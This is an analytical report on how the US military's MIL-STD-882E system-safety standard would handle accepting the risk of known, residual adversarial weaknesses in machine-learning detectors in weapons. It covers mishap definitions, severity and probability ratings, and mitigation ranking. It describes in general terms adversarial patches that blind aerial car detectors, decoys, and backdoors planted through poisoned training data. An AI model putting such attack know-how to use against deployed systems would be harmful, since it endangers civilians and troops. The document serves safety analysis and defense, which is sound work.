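# Accepting the risk of known adversarial weaknesses in military AI under MIL-STD-882E

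## The system-safety standard and adversarial weaknesses in AI

MIL-STD-882E is the US military's standard method for managing the dangers posed by its own equipment. A program's engineers look for hazards, which are real or potential conditions that could lead to a mishap. The standard defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury, damage or loss. The engineers rate how severe and how likely each mishap would be, and they remove or reduce the risk where they can. An official must formally accept any remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it, and higher risks require more senior officials.

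The Department of Defense first issued the standard in 1969, long before military equipment contained machine learning, as some now does. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes the Ground Based Operational Surveillance System, a mobile sensor platform whose software uses machine learning to detect people and vehicles and track them from frame to frame.

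Models of this kind have adversarial weaknesses, which are properties that let someone deliberately cause wrong outputs, for example by altering inputs or corrupting training data. Developers often know about such a weakness and cannot fully remove it. What remains after all chosen mitigations are in place is a residual weakness, and a program that wants to field the system must deal with it. No known public record shows an official accepting the risk of a residual weakness under MIL-STD-882E, so how acceptance would work has to be inferred largely from the rules.

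### Kinds of adversarial weakness

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates attacks on a finished model from attacks on its training.

An attacker can mislead a finished model by altering its input. A change too slight for a person to notice can make the model misclassify an image. Physical objects can also be altered to cause errors. Printed eyeglass frames have misled face recognition systems, and stickers on road signs have misled the classifiers that read them. A decoy can make a model report a target where there is none. Armies have used camouflage and decoys for centuries, but those had to deceive people, whereas a pattern aimed at a model can work even if it looks like nonsense to people.

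Attacks on training corrupt the data the model learns from. Some degrade the model's performance overall, which ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal. Others change its output only in a few chosen cases. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to give a wrong answer whenever a particular trigger appears in the input, and otherwise behaves normally. A backdoored model could therefore pass every acceptance test that does not contain the trigger.

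Keeping a model secret offers limited protection. An attack developed on one model often works on a different model for the same task, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, so an enemy may not need the military's own software. Attackers also do not always need sophisticated tools. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues recount, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had used simple image edits instead of the mathematical optimization that dominates the research literature.

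Safety engineers have started to include such attacks in their lists of causal factors, the mechanisms that can trigger a hazard. Green reproduces one such list by Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School. It includes corrupted training data among the factors that arise before deployment, and adversarial attacks, including deception and false data, among those that arise afterwards.

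### What defenses leave behind

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patterns against an undefended detector that finds cars in aerial images, a task that resembles a military one. They measured the detector's objectness score, which expresses its confidence that an object is present. In simulation, the most effective pattern cut this score by 85.51 percent on average. In physical trials, the best pattern lowered it to between 0.197 and 0.343 of its normal value.

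Woo and Lee assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, so their figures are near the upper end of what such patterns can do. The placement that worked best in simulation did not work best outdoors, so a test team with only a simulator would have ranked the two placements in the wrong order.

Defenses can reduce adversarial weaknesses. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) retrained aerial car detectors on images with the background blacked out and random patches pasted onto the cars. This is meant to make the detector rely on features of the car itself and tolerate some interference with them. The detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on unaltered images. Under attack, it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defenses, and trials with printed patches confirmed the gain. The tests included attackers who knew nothing of the defense and attackers who tailored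 their patterns to it.

A gain of 0.32 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is the best result among several comparisons, and it measures improvement over other defenses, not immunity to attack. Both experiments used civilian cars, and Wang and colleagues worked mainly with a fixed traffic camera, so the numbers do not carry over to tanks or missile launchers. ARMOR's developers had fewer than 1,000 training images, because someone has to label aerial pictures by hand for each site. Military programs probably face the same constraint, since training images of a rival's newest vehicle are unlikely to be easier to obtain.

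Could a program simply add more defenses? Wang and colleagues review the alternatives, and most of them come at a price:

- Varying the training images in routine ways still leaves performance under attack about 20 percent below normal.
- Training directly on attacked images can cost up to 20 percent of accuracy on clean ones, and one method built for object detectors lost 36 percent on a standard accuracy score.
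- Randomized smoothing, which averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of an image, needs thousands of runs for every video frame.

Vassilev and colleagues find the same pattern across the whole field. They single out three families of defense against altered inputs that have held up: training on attacked examples, randomized smoothing, and formal verification, in which software proves that no small change to an input can alter the output. The first two reduce accuracy, and formal verification does not scale well to large models. Many other defenses looked sound until someone seriously attacked them. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another bypassed thirteen published defenses. Widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that often support modern cryptography. Backdoors are arguably a worse problem, because nobody can distinguish them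 from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack.

On this evidence, a program manager who funded every serious defense would still field a detector with some residual weakness. The defenses might also make the detector perform worse when no adversary is present, which is itself a safety problem. The foreword to MIL-STD-882E warns more generally that a measure optimized for one discipline may create hazards in another.

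Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend a tolerable level of this risk, because it depends on the application. For a military system, the system-safety process partly determines that level.

### The eight steps

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), to give the standard its title, covers hardware and software from design to disposal. Its aim is not zero risk. It defines system safety as the use of engineering and management to reach "acceptable risk" within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost, and it defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. No fixed line exists above which a weapon may not go to the field. What the standard prescribes is a route to a decision, in eight steps. They usually run in this order, though a team may have to loop back:

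1. **Document the system-safety approach.** The program manager, who is the official responsible for the program, and the contractor set out how they will manage hazards, which safety requirements apply, and how officials will accept risks.
2. **Identify and document hazards.** Analysts work through the hardware, the software, the interfaces with people, the intended use and the operating environment. They draw on mishap records and on experience with similar systems.
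3. **Assess and document risk.** Each hazard gets a severity category and a probability level, and a matrix converts the pair into a risk level: High, Serious, Medium or Low. Software gets separate treatment, because past data cannot supply its probability of failure.
4. **Identify and document mitigation measures.** The team lists possible remedies and estimates how far each would reduce the risk.
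5. **Reduce risk.** The team weighs cost, feasibility and effectiveness, puts the chosen measures in place, and presents the state of the hazards at technical reviews.
6. **Verify, validate and document the reduction.** Through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, the team confirms that the measures are in place and that they work.
7. **Accept the risk and document it.** Before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, the right authority accepts the risk. For a Serious or High risk, a representative of the users must concur first.
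8. **Manage risk over the life cycle.** The program office goes on looking for hazards after fielding. If it finds a new one, or learns that a known one is worse than it had thought, an authority must accept the new or revised risk.

The wording of these steps does not exclude AI components, but some steps fit adversarial weaknesses better than others. Step 2 relies on mishap records and older systems, and there is little of either for learned models in combat. Step 6 is harder than it looks because a defense that stops known attacks may fail against someone who has studied it, which is why Vassilev and colleagues insist on tests against attackers who adapt. Validation that used only a catalog of known attack patterns would meet the step's literal requirements but establish little.

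The risk from an adversarial weakness can rise suddenly, with no change to the system or its mission, because a researcher has published a better attack. Mechanical equipment seldom has this problem. Step 8 of the standard lists changes that the program office should track after fielding, including changes to hardware, software, users and missions. Outside research is not on the list, but the list is expressly open-ended, and the text on acceptance allows that "other sources" may show a known hazard to be riskier than people had recognized. A sensible reading is that the program should return to the assessment when someone publishes an attack on a similar detector, although the standard leaves it to the program to notice the publication.

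All of this goes into a hazard tracking system, the program's running record of its hazards. At a minimum the record holds:

- the hazards and the mishaps that could follow from them;
- the risk assessments;
- the mitigation measures that the team considered and those it selected;
- the status of each hazard and the verification of any reduction in risk;
- every risk acceptance.

A hazard can carry several ratings in this record. Initial risk is the first assessment and stays fixed as a baseline. Target risk is the level the program manager plans to reach through mitigation. Event risk applies to one configuration of the system during one event, such as a flight test or fielding. A single weakness may therefore need several acceptances over the years. The government and the contractor can both access the record, and the government keeps each acceptance's supporting documents for the life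 of the system.

A well-kept entry for a residual weakness would show a later reader which defenses the team tried, what the test results were and who accepted the risk. But the mandatory minimum doesn't include a description of the adversary, such as who might attack and with what knowledge and resources. It also omits the causal factor, which would be the most natural heading for an adversarial weakness but appears only in an optional task. Under the standard, optional tasks bind a contractor only if the contract names them, whereas the eight steps apply whenever a contract invokes the standard.

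### The order of preference among mitigations

In step 4, the team chooses from remedies that the standard ranks by effectiveness. It should move to a lower-ranked remedy only when those above it are not feasible or not sufficient. The standard gives no examples for AI, so the applications to a vulnerable detector below are illustrations.

The highest-ranked option is to eliminate the hazard through the choice of design. For a detector that an enemy can blind with a printed pattern, this would probably mean not giving a learned model that job. The second option is to alter the design to lower the severity or probability of the mishap, for example through retraining of the kind Wang and colleagues tried, or by limiting what the detector's output can set in motion. The third is to add engineered features that interrupt the chain of events leading to the mishap, such as an independent sensor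 of another type that has to agree before the system acts.

Warning devices rank fourth. They are a mature technology for hazards such as gas leaks and overheating batteries, but not for adversarial inputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that detecting altered inputs is as difficult as building a model that withstands them. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment rank last. This category would include instructing operators not to rely on the detector where an enemy has had time to prepare the ground.

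The lowest-ranked measures are signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Programs should avoid relying on these alone if the potential mishap is Catastrophic or Critical, the two highest severity categories. A program also cannot record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of doctrine, training or warnings, however extensive.

Safety rules for one Air Force test center, the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, quantify this distrust of human vigilance. The rules, which the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued in May, cite a human error rate of between 0.001 and 0.1 in safety-critical work. If a hazard analysis there depends on human action as a main mitigation, the analyst may not rate the mishap as less likely than probability level C, the middle of the range. This rule doesn't bind weapon programs in general, but it suggests how much credit a skeptical reviewer might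 give to a plan that relies on the operator to notice that the detector has gone wrong.

The ranking also allows trade-offs. A program should eliminate a hazard "if possible", and otherwise reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance. Many defenses against adversarial inputs reduce performance, so a manager who rejects a defense because it would cut the detector's accuracy by a fifth is working within the standard. The program should then record the rejected option and its estimated benefit in the hazard tracking system, so that the official who accepts the risk can see them.

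### History, the 2023 amendment and the revision

*Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008) identifies the first version, of July 1969, as the Department of Defense's first system-safety standard. The department reissued it several times and published the current revision, E, on 11 May 2012. Revision E restored detailed task descriptions, which government and industry had requested, and added the "Eliminated" probability level and software safety practices.

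The only substantive amendment since then is Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, which concerns civilian harm. A 2022 action plan on protecting civilians had called for the update so that safety reviews of future weapons would consider features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the change adds a definition of civilian harm, mentions the subject in the foreword, and includes civilian-harm requirements among the examples of requirements that a program should identify in step 1. The other edits are minor, and Hales lists none that deals with AI.

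People inside the department already knew about the gap. Air Force staff had drafted a revision F in January 2021, and Green quotes its cover letter, which calls the guidance in 882E on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The letter attributes this to analysts having assumed for years that software was deterministic, meaning that it always responds to the same input in the same way. The draft was to include a criticality matrix and a criticality index for AI, both still unfinished.

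That draft did not become the new standard. The department had meanwhile set up a joint working group to decide whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, cancel it or replace it with an industry standard. US law requires agencies to use non-government standards where practical, so the group began by looking for one. It identified 31 candidates, judged only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected that one in December 2022. Hales lists its faults, which include that it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval, and so formal acceptance of the risk, before people were exposed to a hazard.

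The group then turned to 882E itself, and by October 2024 its technical members had identified and prioritized 62 gaps in the standard (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). If the department decides to keep the standard, the Air Force is to prepare revision F in increments and then plan revision G. The department's AI office is part of the group's structure, so AI is presumably on the agenda.

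No revision F of MIL-STD-882 appears to be public as of December 2026. GlobalSpec's catalog entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists 882E with Change 1 as the current version, and the Department of the Air Force still cited that version in its rules for Arnold in May 2026.

Guidance on AI has instead developed alongside the standard. In *Workforce Development*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) describe an introductory course on AI system safety at the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the military's acquisition staff. The course combines 882E and Change 1 with separate guidance on machine learning, and it teaches a criticality index for AI functions much like the one left unfinished in the 2021 draft. A more advanced course, then in development, was to cover AI in hazard analyses and risk assessments. The safety office at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has worked on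 its own approach, which Mutuel (2024) presented in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing.

None of these documents amends the standard. A contract that cites only MIL-STD-882E commits the contractor to the eight steps as they stood in 2012, with the civilian-harm wording if the contract cites Change 1. A program office that wants its contractor to analyze adversarial weaknesses in a particular way has to write that into the contract.

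## Whether harm caused by enemy deception is a mishap, and how severe it is

Under MIL-STD-882E, officials accept the risk of mishaps, so a safety team that knows of a residual weakness must first decide whether the harm an enemy could do with it would be a mishap. That depends on two definitions, which the Department of Defense made mandatory wherever a contract invokes the standard. A mishap is an event that results in "unintentional" harm, and a hazard is a condition that could lead to "an unplanned event or series of events".

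Suppose a detector helps a weapon find missile launchers, and an enemy paints the roof of a bus with a pattern that the detector mistakes for a launcher. The weapon fires and kills passengers. No American intended their deaths, but the enemy planned the deception and may have wanted this result. The definitions do not specify whose intention or plan counts.

### Two readings of "unintentional"

Read narrowly, "unintentional" harm excludes any harm that someone causes on purpose. On this reading, deliberate attacks are a matter for security specialists, and MIL-STD-882E does not apply to them.

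On a wide reading, only the intentions of the people who design and operate the system count. They did not mean to hit a bus, so the deaths are a mishap. The hazard is the detector's tendency to mistake a bus for a launcher. The painted roof is a causal factor that triggers this hazard, much as ice on a wing would be for an aircraft.

On the narrow reading, the standard does not require anyone to record the weakness in the hazard tracking system, rate it, or accept it, although other rules may require a cybersecurity official to accept it.

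The foreword to the standard favors the narrow reading. It commits the department to protecting personnel from "accidental" death and injury, and few people would call an ambush accidental. The standard also says it is not intended to make safety staff responsible for hazards that belong to other disciplines, and protection against hostile action is a separate discipline. *Standard Practice for Force Protection and Survivability* (2026), from the engineering standards body SAE, describes force protection as all measures that prevent or mitigate hostile actions against defense and homeland security personnel. MIL-STD-882E itself lists "personnel survivability" separately from safety in its definition of human systems integration, the field that fits equipment to the people who use it.

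These points carry limited weight. The foreword is not a mandatory part of the standard. Force protection, as SAE describes it, concerns the government's own personnel, and an enemy who tricks an American weapon into hitting a bus has not attacked them. If a program left the problem to force protection, there might be nobody working on it.

The mandatory text fits the wide reading better. It requires analysts to look for hazards in the "intended use or application and operational environment", and a weapon's operational environment normally contains an enemy. An optional task on hazard tracking lists the operational environment as an example of a causal factor, along with hardware, software and human factors. The standard defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death or damage, and makes no exception for conditions that an enemy exploits.

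An enemy's deception probably counts as "unplanned" in the standard's sense. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E: Mandatory Definitions*, a briefing from the year the standard came out, explained that the word emphasizes that mishaps are typically not planned events. The definition of a mishap does, however, include negative environmental impacts from planned events, an addition that let environmental specialists use the same method. Those planned events must be the military's own, such as a test firing that pollutes the ground. If "planned" refers to the military's plans in that definition, "unplanned" probably refers to them in the other, and an enemy's deception is not part of those plans.

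The narrow reading also makes the classification depend on what the attacker wanted. Someone who paints a bus to get its passengers killed intends their deaths, but someone who builds a dummy launcher to waste an expensive missile may not care that a family lives next door. Arguably nobody intended the family's deaths, so they would be unintentional and the passengers' deaths would not, although the detector has the same flaw in both cases. An engineer who fills in a hazard record years before a war cannot know a future attacker's motives.

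The wide reading risks covering all of combat. Nobody who designs or flies an aircraft intends the enemy to shoot it down, but recording every such loss as a mishap would be strange. The rule on acceptance suggests a limit, because it covers "known system-related hazards". A workable test would be that the system itself must do the harm, or must be damaged or lost through its own wrong output. The bus passes this test, as does a drone that flies into a hillside because a pattern on the ground confused its navigation software. An aircraft that an enemy missile brings down does not, unless a fault in the aircraft contributed.

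### Friendly fire in the mishap-reporting rules

MIL-STD-882E cites a Department of Defense instruction, *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), which contains a flow chart for deciding whether a mishap occurred. Under the chart, an event is a mishap if it caused death, injury, illness or property damage and that outcome was unintended. Neither the chart nor the standard specifies whose intention matters.

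The instruction then exempts damage or injury "by direct action of an enemy" from its requirements, and separately exempts the results of sabotage, terrorism and crime. But the exemption for enemy action does not cover suspected friendly fire, which requires both a safety investigation and a legal one. The definition of friendly fire includes cases in which forces mistakenly kill their own side while firing at "what is thought to be a hostile force". This definition does not depend on what caused the mistake, so a friendly fire incident would still appear to need a safety investigation if an enemy had tricked the detector.

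This is probably the closest the rules come to a direct answer about fire on friendly troops, and it supports the wide reading. The evidence is weaker for other outcomes. Users consult the exemptions only after deciding that a mishap occurred, which could imply that enemy-caused harm is a mishap that needs no report. However, the same list exempts suicide and death from natural causes, so the drafters may have added exclusions as a precaution, without much thought about the order of the steps.

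An enemy agent who planted a backdoor by corrupting training data during development might count as a saboteur, and the entry on sabotage has no exception for friendly fire. The rules on sabotage and friendly fire would then give opposite results for the same incident.

None of this settles the meaning of MIL-STD-882E, because the instruction's definitions are for its own purposes and the standard takes precedence where the two documents conflict. It is also reasonable to treat the two differently, since a department can keep combat losses out of its accident statistics and still want engineers to look for design flaws that an enemy could use. Excluding those losses may mean that the mishap data analysts consult in step 2 of the safety process contain few losses from deception, even if such losses have happened.

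### The autonomous-weapons directive

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is more explicit about whose intention counts. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of US operations. This definition does not depend on the enemy's intent, so the attack on the bus is an unintended engagement.

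The directive also defines failure and lists its possible causes, including spoofing, decoys, jamming, other enemy countermeasures, infiltration of the supply chain, coding errors and human mistakes. Under the directive, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. This resembles acceptable risk in MIL-STD-882E.

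The directive requires designers to provide system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in accordance with MIL-STD-882E and a cybersecurity instruction. These measures must be appropriate to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorized parties. On a natural reading, system safety has to address unintended engagements, and the directive's definition of failure includes those that begin with a decoy. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that the provision names several disciplines and that deception belongs to cybersecurity. That reply is more convincing for a hacked computer than for a painted roof, which involves no intrusion.

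The directive is limited as evidence because its definitions apply only within it, and it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, such as stand-alone surveillance sensors. Its coverage is also open to dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for an update. The outcome of that debate might change which systems the definition of unintended engagement applies to, but not the definition itself.

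### The 2023 definition of civilian harm

Change 1, the 2023 amendment, made the standard's application to combat more explicit. The definition that Hales reproduces covers the death or injury of civilians, and damage to civilian objects, "resulting from military operations during the conduct of hostilities", with no reference to accident or intention. This makes it harder to argue that the standard covers only peacetime accidents.

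The amendment gives the wide reading only limited support. Hales lists no change to the definitions of mishap or hazard. The amended foreword mentions civilian harm alongside accidental death as a separate item, which may mean that the drafters regarded them as different things. Civilian harm is also broader in one respect, because it includes deaths that a commander foresaw and accepted as lawful collateral damage, and those are not obviously unintentional.

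The department's system-safety office treats system safety and the protection of civilians as related. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a set of slides for a defense-industry conference, presents the amended standard and the autonomous-weapons directive together as policy that supports the protection of civilians. The slides do not discuss deception, but they suggest that the office would be unlikely to dismiss fire on civilians as outside the scope of system safety merely because it happened in combat.

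### The engineering argument for including attackers

Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), engineers who work on automated driving, take the wide reading in *Managing Inherent Risk*. They understand MIL-STD-882E and comparable military standards to deal with harm "not intended by the designers and operators", and they argue that safety engineers must include malicious action, both physical and digital.

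Braun and colleagues' argument depends on distinguishing the cause of a risk from its context. When a company introduces automated cars, the cars cause new risks and road traffic is the context. The developers have to take traffic as they find it and make the cars safe enough for it. With an attack, one can call the attacker the cause, since the risk would not exist without one, or treat attackers as part of the context, like bad weather, and hold the developers responsible for how the system behaves there. Braun and colleagues accept that both descriptions are possible. They hold the developers responsible because the developers have some control, since some designs would carry less risk than others.

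This argument is especially strong for a residual weakness. A program that knows its detector is vulnerable, and rejects a defense because it would reduce accuracy too much, has made a design choice that affects the risk. The choice may be a good one, but the program can hardly attribute all of the resulting risk to the enemy.

Braun and colleagues sort the risks of a defense system into three categories:

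- unintended harm that the system causes, such as debris from an interception falling on a house;
- intended harm that the system causes to a threatening target, which is the purpose of the weapon and a matter for military decisions and the law of war;
- harm from the external threat that the system is supposed to counter.

The example is a ground-based air-defense missile with no learned component and no deception, but the same sorting applies here fairly easily. The attack on the bus is unintended harm that the system causes, like the debris. An enemy missile that gets through belongs with the external threat. This independent line of reasoning supports the limit suggested above on the wide reading.

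The argument's main weakness is that it concerns how engineers should think, while a contractor's duties depend on the contract. Braun and colleagues also concede that the distinction between cause and context depends on the system's boundary, which is hard to draw for networked weapons and which people with different interests will draw differently.

On balance the wide reading is better, provided it covers only harm done by the system or through its own wrong output. It fits the mandatory text better, and the friendly-fire rules and the directive both support it. It is still an interpretation, and a contractor could defend the narrow one in good faith. A program office that wants deception in the hazard analysis would do well to write the wide reading into the contract and into the safety approach it documents in step 1.

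### Missed targets

Some results of deception are not mishaps on either reading. If a pattern hides a real launcher and the weapon never fires, the mission has failed, but the system has not hurt anyone. Much of the published research measures this kind of attack. For instance, the printed patterns that Woo and Lee tested lowered a detector's confidence that a car was present. In a weapon that fires only at what it detects, the immediate effect would be a missed target.

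A missed detection becomes a mishap if what the system does next causes unintended harm. A missile that loses its target may fly on into a village, and an uncrewed truck that fails to recognize a soldier may run the soldier over. The same weakness can be only a performance problem in one use but a safety hazard in another, so a program cannot classify it without knowing what the rest of the system does with the detector's output.

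Defensive systems are the hard case. Suppose software on an armored vehicle is supposed to detect incoming rockets and trigger an interceptor, but an enemy has found a way to make its rockets invisible to the software, and one kills the crew. This is better seen as a failure of protection than as a mishap, because the enemy fired the rocket intending to kill. Braun and colleagues would treat it as harm from an external threat, and the Department of Defense reporting rules would probably exempt it as direct enemy action. Someone could still argue that the interceptor performs a safety-critical function, which MIL-STD-882E defines as one whose failure to operate will "directly result" in a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. Even if the harm is not a mishap, the program has to deal with it through its performance requirements and tests.

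### How to assign a severity category

Once a team has decided that it is dealing with a potential mishap, it rates the severity. The Department of Defense provides four categories, with criteria for people, the environment and money:

| Category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
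| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three personnel in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness with at least one lost work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness with no lost work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

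The team describes the mishap, considers what it could do under each heading, and takes the most severe result, even if the mishap meets only one criterion for it. Severity covers what "could" result, while a separate probability level covers how likely the mishap is. Monetary loss is the estimated cost of repairing or replacing equipment and facilities, cleaning up the environment and dealing with injuries, plus environmental liabilities and any known fines. The definition does not list the tactical value of a lost asset.

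One hazard can lead to several mishaps, and the team has to assess each of them. A detector that an enemy can fool might lead to at least the three mishaps below. The prices are invented for illustration.

In a friendly-fire case, the hazard is that the detector can classify a friendly vehicle as hostile. The causal factor is a pattern an enemy has placed on or near the vehicle, and the mishap is that the weapon hits the vehicle. If a crew is on board, someone could die, so the severity is Catastrophic whatever the vehicle cost. If the vehicle is uncrewed and worth $4 million, and nobody is nearby, the severity is Critical.

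The attack on the civilian bus is also Catastrophic, because the criteria include "death" without qualification and the standard requires analysts to consider effects on the public. The criteria for lesser injuries fit civilians less well, since they refer to hospitalized "personnel" and lost work days. This seldom matters, because a weapon that can injure people can usually kill them.

The treatment of indirect harm is a more serious gap. If the detector mistakes a pumping station for a launcher, and the strike destroys $300,000 of equipment without hurting anyone, the monetary criterion makes the mishap Marginal, even if a town loses its water. The 2023 definition of civilian harm extends to essential services, but Hales lists no corresponding change to the severity criteria. A team could rate the mishap Catastrophic because people without clean water may die, but the standard does not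 specify how far to trace consequences.

A strike on a real target can also become a mishap. Suppose a commander approves an attack on a launcher and accepts some risk to people nearby, but a pattern next to the launcher shifts the aim point toward a crowded building. Under the Department of Defense directive, collateral damage counts as an unintended engagement when it is unacceptable and exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The extra deaths in the building would be the mishap, and its severity would again be Catastrophic.

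**Loss of the platform.** If a drone crashes with nobody underneath, the severity depends only on monetary loss and environmental damage. By monetary loss alone, losing a $15 million drone would be Catastrophic, a $4 million drone Critical, and a $50,000 drone Negligible. For cheap drones, rating one crash at a time may understate the problem, because every copy of a model has the same weakness. An enemy who learned how to crash one $50,000 drone could crash 200, a $10 million loss. A mishap can be a "series of events", so a team could reasonably rate a mass crash as a single Catastrophic mishap, in addition to the Negligible rating for one drone.

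The severity categories do not match the classes that investigators use after an accident. The Department of Defense reporting instruction puts damage of $2 million or more in Class A, its highest class, so the $4 million drone would be a Critical loss in the hazard record and a Class A mishap in the accident statistics. An analyst who used Class A records to estimate how often Catastrophic mishaps occur would count many smaller losses. The instruction is also inconsistent about destroyed drones. A flow chart excludes only the three lighter groups of drones from the rule that any destroyed aircraft is Class A, but the glossary excludes all drones unless they meet the cost or injury threshold.

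### One death and fifty deaths

A single death puts a mishap in the highest severity category, Catastrophic, so a strike that kills one person gets the same rating as one that kills fifty. Since most weapons can kill at least one person, most unintended engagements will be Catastrophic.

The risk level then depends only on probability. In the Department of Defense matrix, a Catastrophic mishap is a High risk if its probability is Frequent, Probable or Occasional, a Serious risk if it is Remote, and a Medium risk if it is Improbable. The risk level determines how senior an official must accept the risk.

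This can rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose one mishap would kill one person and has a probability *p*, which the team rates as Occasional. Another would kill fifty people and is ten times less likely, and the team rates it as Remote. The expected number of deaths is *p* for the first mishap and 50 × *p*/10, or 5*p*, for the second. The second is five times worse by this measure, but it is only a Serious risk, while the first is High. Deception makes the problem more pressing because an enemy who wants to cause a scandal can choose to paint a full bus rather than an empty one.

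The scale also fails to reflect some useful mitigations. Hales reports that the civilian-harm action plan that led to Change 1 called for safety reviews to consider "scalable yield", which lets the user choose a smaller explosion. Even if a smaller explosion would cut the potential deaths from fifty to one, the mishap would remain Catastrophic. The rating improves only if a fatal mishap also becomes less likely.

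A program can partly correct for this. The standard allows a program to tailor the severity definitions and the matrix if it derives them from the standard's own tables and obtains formal approval under the policy of its military department or agency. A tailored scale could, for example, divide the Catastrophic category by the number of potential deaths. Without approval, the team can still include the estimated number of casualties in the hazard record. This would not change which official has to accept the risk, but the official would know whether the mishap could kill one person or fifty.

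## Why mishap frequency is hard to define when an enemy chooses the moment

Most mishaps that an enemy could cause through a weapon's residual weakness are Catastrophic, so their risk level depends on probability. Safety engineers prefer to estimate probability from how often something has gone wrong. This works well for a fuel pump, which fails regardless of who depends on it, but much less well for a detector when an enemy can choose whether and when to deceive it.

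### Probability levels and the risk matrix

The Department of Defense defines six probability levels in MIL-STD-882E and describes each for a single item and for a fleet. An appendix adds example numbers.

| Level | Single item | Fleet or inventory | Example number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | Continuously experienced | 10⁻¹ (1 in 10) or more |
| B, Probable | Will occur several times in its life | Will occur frequently | 10⁻² to just under 10⁻¹ |
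| C, Occasional | Likely to occur sometime in its life | Will occur several times | 10⁻³ to just under 10⁻² |
| D, Remote | Unlikely, but possible in its life | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻³ |
| E, Improbable | So unlikely that it may never happen to the item | Unlikely, but possible | Under 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) |
| F, Eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | None |

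Each number is a frequency, the actual or expected number of mishaps divided by a specified exposure. The exposure can be the life of one item, or a number of missile firings, flight hours, miles driven, systems fielded or years of service. For example, five mishaps in 10,000 flights give a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, which counts as Remote.

These numbers are only guidance. *Eight Element Process Changes* (Gill, 2012), a briefing on the new standard, explains that revision E removed the numerical definitions from the main text and kept an example in the appendix. Under the mandatory text, representative data on frequency are still generally preferable to the verbal descriptions, which programs use when no such data exist. A program must document any numerical definitions it uses.

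The matrix then combines probability with severity.

| Severity | A, Frequent | B, Probable | C, Occasional | D, Remote | E, Improbable | F, Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

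Even without an enemy, the risk level depends on how exposure is measured. Suppose a faulty part causes one fatal drone crash in every 2 million flight hours, and each drone flies 4,000 hours in its life. Per flight hour, the frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is Improbable, so the risk is Medium. Per drone lifetime, it is 2 × 10⁻³, which is Occasional, so the risk is High. The standard's verbal descriptions do not settle which measure to use. It describes Occasional as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item", but an event with a 1-in-500 chance of happening in a drone's lifetime is not likely. The description and the numerical range agree only if the exposure is much shorter than the item's life.

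For a mechanical fault, a program can choose one measure of exposure, such as flight hours, and keep to it, because doubling the hours roughly doubles the mishaps. Attacks have no such natural unit, since an enemy does not try to deceive drones twice as often just because they fly twice as long.

A team can at least separate what it can measure from what it can't. For one mission:

probability of a mishap = probability of an attack × probability that the attack produces a wrong output × probability that the wrong output leads to a mishap

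The middle factor is the conditional success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the wrong output. Testers can measure it for attacks they know about. Engineers can estimate the last factor by analyzing the rest of the system. The probability of an attack is harder to estimate, for four reasons that vary in strength.

### An attack rate that responds to the defender

The attack rate depends partly on the design that the team is rating. An enemy may stop trying to deceive a detector once a second sensor has to agree with it, and may try harder if the military lets the weapon fire without a human check. By contrast, installing a backup pump does not make the first pump fail less often. Haimes (2011), in *On the Complex Quantification of Risk*, takes this interdependence between a threat and the state of its target as a premise for quantifying terrorism risk. Deploying a system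 can also create new threats. Braun and colleagues point out that an air-defense system may reduce the danger from the air but become a target itself.

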